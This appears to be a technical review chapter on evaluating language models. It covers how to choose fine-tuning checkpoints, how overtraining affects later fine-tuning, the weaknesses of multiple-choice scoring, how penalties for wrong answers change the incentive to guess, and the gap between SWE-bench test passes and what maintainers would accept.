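The study covered 75 fine-tuning runs with 1,038 checkpoints in total. The models had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and most of the runs taught mathematics, using about 2,700 examples. Within a typical run, the best checkpoint scored 3.5 percentage points higher than the worst, so the choice of checkpoint seemed to matter. But choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss gave results 0.76 points worse than keeping the last one (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.32).

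Chang and colleagues also tried two rules based on the models' written answers. One keeps the checkpoint with the most correct answers to validation questions. The other needs no answer key. It finds the most common answer to each question across all the checkpoints, then keeps the checkpoint that gives these answers most often. The table compares the checkpoint each rule chose with the last one on separate test questions. The mathematics column covers the 60 runs with complete records. The commonsense column covers 12 new runs, for which the team fixed its procedure before training.

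| Rule for choosing | Mathematics, points vs last checkpoint (95% interval) | Commonsense, points vs last checkpoint (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |
| Most correct answers | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) |
| Most agreement | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) | +0.12 (−0.03 to +0.28) |

Both answer-based rules clearly beat loss, by 0.7 to 1.1 points, but neither clearly beat the last checkpoint, which a developer can choose without any validation questions. The intervals allow for gains of a few tenths of a point over the last checkpoint, but rule out an average gain close to the 3.5-point spread.

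Increasing the validation set from 32 questions to about 300 improved the mathematics results of the correct-answer rule by 0.32 points, and increasing it from 32 to 1,024 improved the rule's commonsense results by 0.87 points. The same increases had no clear effect on the results of choosing by loss, which suggests that loss does badly because it measures the wrong thing rather than because the sample is small.

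Using loss does not always carry a penalty, though. In a further test on 12 of the existing runs, with 1,024 new school mathematics questions for validation, the loss rule was only 0.10 points behind the last checkpoint, with an interval from almost a point worse to more than a point better.

Much of the apparent difference between checkpoints is due to luck. The team split each test set into two halves and chose the checkpoint with the most correct answers on one half. That checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points on the half used for choosing, but by only 0.05 points on the other half. Luck inflates the top checkpoint's score just as it inflates the best score among ten equally good models, so a developer who chooses a checkpoint on a benchmark needs to test it on other items to measure how good it is.

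The setup of these runs may also have favoured the last checkpoint. The learning rate fell steadily towards the end of each run, so earlier checkpoints were saved while the updates were larger and the model hadn't settled. The questions also had short answers that a program could check, whereas *Instruct-SkillMix* used open-ended answers and far more epochs than most of these runs. These differences may be why the choice of checkpoint mattered so much more there.

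### Comparing finished runs

A checkpoint from the second epoch of an eight-epoch run differs from the result of a two-epoch run. Both models have seen the same examples twice, but the checkpoint was saved while the learning rate was still high, whereas the two-epoch run has completed its learning-rate schedule. Comparing checkpoints requires only one training run. Comparing runs of different lengths requires training each one separately, but it shows what a developer would get by planning a shorter or longer run.

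In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) compared finished runs, and loss did much better. They fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on data from four commercial tasks, with 224 combinations of model, task, training method, learning rate and batch size. Each run made one pass over 5,000 examples. A judge model graded the answers by criteria the customers had helped develop.

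O'Neill and colleagues put the four tasks on a common scale and measured how well loss and judged quality agreed within each recipe, meaning one model and one training method. The rank correlations ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 means lower loss always went with higher quality. Loss was therefore a moderate to very good guide for choosing the learning rate and batch size. The correlation disappeared in two small groups of runs with similar losses. It is similarly hard to separate nearly equal models by loss in pretraining.

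Loss was not a reliable way to compare models from different families. Among nine models that had not yet been fine-tuned, lower loss went with better answers within the Qwen family and within the Llama family. But on some tasks, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size and still got worse grades. Units may again be part of the problem, since the study measured loss per token rather than per byte.

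These results are compatible with those of Chang and colleagues. A model that sees each example once has little chance to memorize it, so differences in loss mostly reflect how well the learning rate and batch size worked. Most of the runs Chang and colleagues studied went over their examples about three times, and some about nine, which gives a model more chance to develop the overconfidence that raises loss without changing answers.

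O'Neill and colleagues also found that validation loss and judged quality diverged when they varied the number of epochs. They trained separate runs of one, two, four and eight epochs, each with a full learning-rate schedule. Validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs in every case and then rose, by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks. Early stopping would have ended training at about two epochs, although the judged quality of answers held steady or rose slightly in the longer runs.

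Two epochs was still a sensible place to stop, because the extra passes did not reliably improve performance on the task and often damaged the model's general ability to follow instructions. On IFEval, a test of whether answers obey explicit instructions such as a word limit, one model's score fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. Neither the loss nor the judge's grades on the customer's task measured that damage. O'Neill and colleagues found that new examples were a better use of computation, because replacing a second pass over 5,000 examples with 5,000 new ones lowered the loss in every comparison.

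One further eight-epoch run used a constant learning rate. It ended with almost the same validation loss as the ordinary version, 0.13 against 0.14, but scored 0.15 on IFEval instead of 0.39. Although this is only one run, it shows that the schedule can matter a lot, and that models with nearly equal loss can differ greatly in how well they follow instructions, which users would notice.

The study probably makes loss look like a better guide for choosing a checkpoint than it would be elsewhere. The team produced its training examples by revising answers until they passed the same evaluation that later graded the models, so imitating the examples was closely related to scoring well. That isn't true of an ordinary collection of example answers.

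### When another training stage follows

Many developers follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and receives a reward for good ones. The best checkpoint for starting reinforcement learning may not be the one that gives the best answers before it.

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that more epochs of fine-tuning steadily improved a model's scores but reduced what it gained from reinforcement learning afterwards. The rise in validation loss was informative here, because models with higher loss tended to gain less. In *EvoLM* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model for 1 to 32 epochs. Scores on familiar kinds of problems rose until about eight epochs, but models trained too long gained less from later reinforcement learning.

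Validation loss was also useful for choosing a checkpoint in a study of programming tasks. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) sampled 100 programs from a model for each task and counted the task as solved if at least one passed the tests. On one benchmark, validation loss was 0.409 after the first epoch, 0.389 after the second and 0.444 after the third. On the benchmarks checked, the epoch with the lowest loss was among the best by the 100-program measure, and a fixed three epochs was too long.

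A plausible shared reason is that reinforcement learning and repeated sampling both work better when the model can still produce a variety of answers. Overfitting concentrates the model's probability on a few answers, which raises the loss on held-out ones. If users see only one answer, the lost variety may not matter to them. Whether the rise in loss indicates a problem can therefore depend on how the developer intends to use the model.

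### Longer pretraining and worse results after fine-tuning

A similar problem can arise a stage earlier, in pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned published checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints kept improving with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a standard science test.

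Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model's parameters more sensitive to change. They tested it by adding random noise of a fixed size to the parameters of small models, and the damage grew with the length of pretraining. The loss after a change is the original loss plus the damage:

loss after change = loss before change + damage

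Suppose three successive checkpoints have losses of 3.00, 2.90 and 2.87, and the damage is 0.05, 0.08 and 0.15. Adding the damage to the loss gives 3.05, 2.98 and 3.02, so the second checkpoint is the best starting point even though the third has the lowest loss.

They also prove a version of this for a simple linear network that learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² of squared error, but random noise in the parameters then adds at least 2dγ²σ, where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. Once 2dγ² is larger than σ, learning another feature adds more error than it removes. The proof shows how the effect can arise, but it can't be used to predict when it will in real language models, because they are not linear.

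The published OLMo checkpoints do not establish the cause, as Springer and colleagues acknowledge. They come from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later checkpoints had trained both on more text and at lower rates. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the falling rate is a large part of the cause. They studied SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining and dropped only near the end. When the rate dropped, the model's loss of ability in fine-tuning rose sharply. The timing suggests that the falling rate contributed, though Rofin and colleagues note that it does not prove causation.

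The falling learning rate can't explain everything, either. Springer and colleagues trained small models from scratch on different amounts of text and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. More pretraining still made the models more fragile. On some tasks the final results got worse even with the best fine-tuning rate for each model, while on others a lower fine-tuning rate avoided the problem. They found no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model up to 3 trillion tokens, so this is not a general reason to cut pretraining short.

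Varying the learning rate schedule can test whether the model with the lowest pretraining loss is the best one to fine-tune. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compares models of 1 and 8 billion parameters pretrained with either a constant or a falling learning rate. At 8 billion parameters, the constant-rate model's validation loss was 0.127 higher than the lowest loss among the other models, but after fine-tuning it scored 1.1 points higher than the best of them, averaged over three tests. The same reversal occurred at 1 billion parameters, where the advantage was 0.3 points. Yano and colleagues tried many fine-tuning learning rates for every model, so one badly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the result. A developer who chose by pretraining loss would have discarded the better starting model at both sizes.

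Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained models on molecules written as strings of symbols and then used them to predict 36 chemical properties. Pretraining loss fell throughout four epochs, but the property predictions were best before the end of the first. The learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up, so a falling learning rate can't have caused this mismatch.

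How much the extra training hurt depended on how the researchers used the model. Results mostly leveled off when they fine-tuned all of it, but tended to get worse when they left the pretrained part unchanged and trained only a simple predictor on top. In that second setup, lower pretraining loss went with worse predictions on 26 of the 36 tasks. Loss also fell on the molecules used in these tasks, so unfamiliar molecules don't explain the mismatch. The models kept improving at filling in missing symbols after that had stopped helping them predict properties. Larger models usually predicted better, so loss was a reasonable guide for choosing model size but a poor one for choosing training time. Sagawa and Kojima recommend testing candidates on a small validation set from the intended task.

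### A practical procedure

For a fine-tuned model that will go straight to users, the evidence supports the following steps:

1. Use validation loss to catch failed runs and to narrow down learning rates and batch sizes within one model and method. Don't use it to compare model families, or to end a run just because it has started to rise.
2. Set the number of epochs by comparing a few complete runs, for example of one, two and four epochs, each with its own full learning-rate schedule. If more good examples are available, add those before adding passes.
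3. Keep the last checkpoint of each run unless there is good evidence for another. To look for it, have the checkpoints answer several hundred held-out questions typical of the intended use, and grade the answers as users would.
4. Include a test of general abilities that the model should retain, since neither loss nor grades on the new task will reveal their decline.
5. Fix the choice, then compare it with the last checkpoint on questions that played no part in choosing. If the difference is within the margin of error, keep the last checkpoint.

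If another training stage follows, each candidate checkpoint should go through a small version of that stage before the checkpoints are compared. This applies to pretrained models awaiting fine-tuning and to fine-tuned models awaiting reinforcement learning. Running the small version takes more work than reading a loss curve, but it is the most direct way to find out which checkpoint will produce the best final model.

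## Right-or-wrong scoring: multiple choice and the reward for guessing

Most benchmarks for finished models grade answers and ignore the probabilities behind them. The usual metric is accuracy. Many benchmarks give the model a list of possible answers, which users rarely do, and nearly all benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Both practices can make accuracy a poor guide to how useful a model's answers are.

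### How a program grades multiple choice

A multiple-choice item consists of a question, a right answer and several wrong ones. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) describes three ways of presenting it. In the cloze format, the model sees only the question, and the evaluator computes how probable each answer's text is as a continuation:

score = log P(token 1 | question) + log P(token 2 | question, token 1) + …

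The option with the highest score counts as the model's choice. In the letter format, the prompt contains the question and the labelled options, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. A hybrid format lists the options without labels and scores their full text. Evaluators can also let a model write out its reasoning and then take the answer letter from its response.

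The cloze format is sensitive to wording. Every extra token lowers the score, so short options have an advantage. Suppose a wrong option is one token with a probability of 0.2, and the right one is four tokens with a probability of 0.6 each. The scores are −1.61 and −2.04, so the wrong option scores higher. Dividing by the number of tokens changes them to −1.61 and −0.51, and the right option scores higher. This correction doesn't fully solve the problem. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) points out that two phrasings of the same answer can score differently because one uses rarer words.

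The letter format avoids this, but it puts the right answer in front of the model.

### Finding the answer without the question

*Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) tested whether language models could pick the right option without seeing the question. In 11 of 12 cases they did significantly better than a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Accuracy was highest on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, where one model reached 58.5%. HellaSwag was also the only dataset in the study with right answers written by people and wrong ones written by a model, so a difference in style may have given the answers away.

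In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model to use such clues. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to choose the right answer from the options alone, and tested it on items it had not trained on.

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 39% |
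| MMLU-Pro (a harder version with ten options) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |

Some of these correct answers are lucky guesses. If the model recognized a share k of the answers on MMLU-Pro and guessed the rest, its accuracy would be k + (1 − k)/10, so 41% corresponds to k of about 34%. The same calculation for MMLU gives about 19%. MMLU-Pro added options to make guessing harder, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote them, and the clues apparently got stronger.

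The clues are difficult to remove. The original TruthfulQA had several wrong options per question, and a model could do well by picking the odd one out. Its makers released a version with only one wrong option, which is the one in the table. Other researchers cleaned up HellaSwag to produce GoldenSwag, and a model that saw only the options did worse on it than on HellaSwag. After fine-tuning, however, Chandak and colleagues' model scored 93% on GoldenSwag, higher than on HellaSwag.

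These results show how much information the options contain, but not how much that information contributes to a normal score. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that also sees the question may not need the clues in the options.

### How much elimination helps

A model can also use the options legitimately by ruling out the wrong ones. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They took several questions on the same passage, image or topic, put all their options into one list, and asked the model to assign an answer to each question. With five four-option questions, the list has 20 entries. The chance of guessing all five answers falls from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1.9 million, but a model that recognizes the right answers should score the same.

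All 18 models lost accuracy. On QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, the strongest model fell from 95.5% to 92.3%, while one of the weakest fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. The drop came from plausible wrong answers rather than from the longer list alone. When the team replaced the wrong options with right answers to unrelated questions, every text model did at least as well on QuALITY as in ordinary multiple choice. The models answered with little or no reasoning, so the drop may be smaller in normal use.

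Multiple choice therefore inflates the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones, so it understates the differences between them. It still ranked the text models in much the same order as the pooled lists, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. The correlations were lower on images and video, at 0.65 to 0.82, and one model fell from fourth place to last of nine on MMMU-Pro.

Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, used a simpler method, asking models to find the one misspelled Korean sentence among as many as 100. They too found that strong results with few options can overstate a model's competence.

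### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, which leaves out the options. The model being tested is given only the question and writes its own answer. A second model is then given the question, that answer and the reference answer, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing. This comparison is easier than the usual task of a judge model, which is to decide whether an answer is right without a reference.

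The team first checked the method on difficult problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, because a program can reliably grade free-form answers to them. They used Scott's π to measure agreement, which is 1 if two graders always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

| Way of grading Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement with the program (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek v3 | 0.98 |
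| Answer matching by a model with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| True-or-false verdict on each option separately | 0.43 |
| Standard multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze | 0.07 |

In standard multiple choice, 85% of the errors gave the model credit for a problem it could not solve on its own. The true-or-false method shows why checking only averages is not enough. It put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its π of 0.43 means that it disagreed with the program on more than a quarter of the problems. The averages were close because wrongly given credit and wrongly denied credit nearly cancelled out.

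People graded 800 ordinary-language responses from four leading models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Recent models that judged whether a response matched the reference answer agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Multiple-choice scores agreed with the human graders much less. The human graders also compared responses with the reference answers, so this shows that models can do the comparison as well as people, but not that the reference answers are correct.

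Switching methods also changed rankings. Among 17 models, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably in the MMLU-Pro ranking, while several small commercial models built for chat rose. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy dropped by more than 20%, and the best model scored 60%.

Rankings don't always change, though. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked six models the same news questions with five options and with none. Accuracy was lower without options, by about 15% for GPT-5, but the ranking was identical. Six models form only 15 pairs that could swap places, compared with 136 for the 17 models in Chandak and colleagues' study. Together, the studies suggest that multiple choice adequately separates models that are far apart, is less reliable for close ones, and poorly estimates how often a model would answer correctly without options.

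Multiple choice is traditionally defended as cheap and reproducible, and reproducibility is the better argument. The cost argument is weak because models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider, and answer matching cost about the same or less overall. But a letter is either right or wrong, whereas a matching model might accept a vague answer or one that lists several possibilities. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could exploit this, and they suggest also reporting multiple-choice results as a check. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) likewise warns that open answers shift the problem from the options to the grading.

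Evaluators also cannot convert every multiple-choice benchmark into open-ended questions. Many questions make sense only with their options, such as those that ask which of several statements is true. Removing questions that were too vague or had several right answers cut the datasets by more than half, and science and mathematics questions made up a larger share of what remained.

### Why a guess always pays

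In multiple choice, one of the options is also supposed to be right. Eltahir and colleagues deleted the right answer from some questions and told the models that they could reply "none". On QuALITY, seven of the eight open models still chose an option on 87 to 100% of the questions that no longer had a right answer. Two Gemini models with almost the same accuracy, 75.0% and 75.3%, did so on 28% and 70% of these questions, respectively.

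Ordinary scoring gives developers little reason to correct this. Suppose a model's best answer has probability p of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, the expected scores are

answering: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

"I don't know": 0

If correct answers score 1 and wrong answers and abstentions score 0, a model with any chance of being right has a higher expected score if it answers than if it abstains. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and argue that it helps explain why models still hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods.

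For example, a model might reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it guesses, it can expect 68 right answers and 32 false ones. If it answers "I don't know" to those 40, it gives 60 right answers and no false ones, but its accuracy is lower.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)L. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

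L = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here by mistake.) The expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points for a model that is 80% sure and 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points for one that is 60% sure, so the second model should abstain. In the example with 100 questions, the guessing model now scores 68 − 96 = −28 and the other still scores 60.

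Exams for people have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues mention several Indian entrance exams, the American Mathematics Competitions and earlier versions of the SAT.

### Ten benchmarks and two models

Kalai and colleagues checked how ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards treat abstention. Nine of them, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and the programming benchmark SWE-bench, score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a judge model rate answers from 1 to 10. Even on that scale, an admission of ignorance might get a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual errors gets a 5 or 6.

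One of the nine, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its actual accuracy. This doesn't fill the gap, because a model that answers every question wrongly and reports 0% confidence each time has a perfect calibration error of zero.

OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate*, which accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows below apply penalties to its figures.

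| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | −4 | −51 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate, although it makes almost three times as many errors. Deducting more than about 0.04 points per error reverses the order. Deducting a full point per error gives both models negative scores, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would beat them. That doesn't make such a program more useful in general, since most questions users ask are probably easier than these.

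The example also weakens the claim that accuracy scores cause hallucination to persist. OpenAI released the newer model even though its accuracy was two points lower. A developer that cares about errors can evidently accept a lower score, though it still has an incentive not to.

### Telling the model what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty for wrong answers in the question. If the scoring rule is hidden, a model that abstains when unsure and one that guesses may both be reasonable, and their scores depend on which approach happens to suit the rule. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of their paper published in *Nature*, calls a question with a stated rule an open rubric.

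In a rerun of SimpleQA with no stated scoring rule, GPT-5-mini had lower accuracy than o4-mini, 16.0% against 20.6%. When the instructions specified that only right answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and scored higher than o4-mini, 21.8% against 20.2%. Its lower accuracy in the first run had come from abstaining when it could have guessed, not from having less knowledge.

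The team also tested whether different scoring rules would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucination. In this method, a model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table shows the average score per question before and after adding this step.

| Model | No penalty, no rule stated | Error costs 1, no rule stated | Error costs 1, rule stated |
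|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Plain accuracy discourages the method for all four models, and a penalty encourages it. The middle column shows that this is true even when the model isn't told about the penalty. When the models were told the rule, they could adjust to it, and they scored 0.03 to 0.20 higher even without the extra step. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores without the extra step, so they were still answering too many questions.

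The main objection to stated rules is that users hardly ever state one. Somebody who asks a chatbot about a medicine doesn't add that wrong answers lose nine points, so a model that is careful only on request will not be careful then. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a benchmark for systems that look up documents before answering, deliberately keeps its scoring rule secret, and so measures how cautious a product is as shipped. It deducts 4 points for an error, which makes answering worthwhile only above 80% confidence. While a stated penalty tests whether a model can adjust its caution, a buyer whose users will ask questions without stating a rule needs a hidden one, which tests whether the model's default caution suits a particular use.

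A model may score poorly under a penalty for wrong answers because it misjudges how likely it is to be right or because it fails to act on that judgment. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) examines the second cause by asking models to state their confidence, then comparing their actual scores with what they would have earned by abstaining whenever that confidence was below the threshold.

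### Penalties on leaderboards in 2026

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. A wrong guess about an acronym may waste a minute, while a wrong figure for an elevator's load limit could kill someone. The simplest choice is to deduct 1 point per error, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic used this net score in its 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6.

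The testing company Artificial Analysis uses the same rule in AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that only three leading models scored above zero at launch. Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%. But when they didn't answer correctly, Grok 4 gave a wrong answer 64% of the time and GPT-5 81% of the time, so their net scores were roughly 0 and −10.

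Artificial Analysis' revised benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, appeared in October 2026. By the start of November, Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model on it, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54 to Claude's 46. The published figures imply that Claude answered about 22% of the questions wrong, while Gemini got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Claude is therefore the better choice for a user if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and Gemini is better if it does more. Publishing the shares of right, wrong and missing answers, rather than only a net score, lets users make this calculation with their own penalty for errors.

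Artificial Analysis also changed its Intelligence Index, a widely used overall ranking. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that version 4.0 dropped MMLU-Pro. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) lists nine evaluations for version 5.0, none of which is a conventional multiple-choice exam. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a model checks free-form answers to HLE-Diamond, a revised set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, against the reference answers. That test makes up 10% of the index and still scores answers as right or wrong.

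AA-Omniscience makes up another 15%, of which 10% is for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate, the share of a model's non-right responses that are wrong answers. These weights imply a confidence threshold that depends on the model. If A is its accuracy and H its hallucination rate, one more guess raises the index only if its chance of being right is above

1 / (3 − 2A − H)

With a hallucination rate of 40%, the confidence threshold for guessing is 50% for a model with 30% accuracy and about 63% for one with 50% accuracy. The more accurate model needs more confidence before a guess is likely to raise its score because it has fewer responses that aren't correct, so each error makes up a larger share of them. The harm a false answer does to users doesn't follow that pattern, so the index discourages wild guessing but doesn't match its penalty to the harm for any particular user.

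## Coding tests and code that maintainers would accept

Evaluators can grade a program by running it, so coding benchmarks don't need answer options or a second model to compare answers. They usually measure the share of tasks on which the code passes a set of tests. But a developer who uses AI on real software also needs its maintainers to accept the code. Tests can pass code that maintainers would reject and fail code that does everything the task asked for.

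### How SWE-bench Verified scores a patch

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Each task began as an issue, meaning a bug report or a request for a change. Someone later resolved it with a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review before they merge it into the code. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch, a set of edits to the code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the benchmark then uses two groups of tests, which the model never sees:

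1. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place. They check whether the patch resolves the issue.
2. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix. They check whether the patch has broken anything that used to work.

A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both groups. The score is the share of tasks with a correct patch.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected with the help of 93 software developers. Three developers checked each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three found a serious flaw. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, most often because the tests might reject valid solutions. Most of the 500 tasks are small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of them in under an hour, that 87%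 are bug fixes, and that nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django.

A wrong patch can pass if the tests don't run the code it changed, or if they run it but check too little. *SWE-ABS* (2026) calls these coverage gaps and semantic blind spots. Wrong patches can also pass because the standard procedure runs only the test files that the human fix modified. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that ignoring the project's other test files raises scores noticeably. It also found wrong patches that passed all the developers' tests. Of the patches that were certainly wrong, 36.4% were wrong because they made extra changes to the program's behavior. Better tests can catch such errors, but they don't measure whether the code is readable or fits the rest of the project.

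### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, compared the test results with maintainers' decisions. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers worked in private copies of the projects on GitHub and decided whether to accept each patch or request changes.

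METR didn't tell the maintainers which patches came from AI. This matters because reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human ones without further explanation, even when both had passed the automated checks. This held for all eight types of change surveyed. METR notes that the maintainers could still have told the patches apart by recognizing the style of AI code or remembering the human patches.

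The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. METR treats this as a measure of noise in the reviews and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers would merge patches for 34% of tasks, the adjusted rate is

34% / 68% = 50%

Without the adjustment, the tests' pass rate was on average 34.9 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate. With it, the gap was 24.2 points (standard error 2.7). Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have merged the models' patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

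The adjustment is correct if maintainers reject 32% of good patches by chance and never accept a bad one. The adjusted rate is too high if they sometimes accept bad patches, and too low if they accepted some human patches because they remembered them. The 68% baseline comes from only 47 patches, and METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty from that small sample. Sampling noise alone could put the true baseline anywhere from about 55% to 81%, giving a gap of 16 to 30 points, so noise in the baseline can't account for the whole gap.

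METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, they reviewed 31 such patches across 27 tasks and found only one task where valid work had failed the tests.

The maintainers had three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests. Some patches had poor code quality, such as needless length or disregard for the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the code or didn't solve the reported problem. The mix of problems varied by model. Maintainers accepted few more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of Opus 4's rejected patches had only quality problems, where the older model's would have failed the tests. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Anthropic's best models at the time, but its code quality was much worse.

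These differences can also affect rankings. METR converted both measures into a time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate.

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
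| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second when scored by the tests but ties for last when scored by the maintainers. These estimates are rough because most of the tasks are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate beyond them. Differences of two or four minutes in the right-hand column therefore mean little, but the best model's drop from 50 minutes to 8 is large enough to matter to anyone who uses time horizons to forecast progress.

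The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. The maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the tests' pass rate (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). For scikit-learn, the gap tended to narrow. The gap itself appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the pytest figure may partly reflect a strict reviewer.

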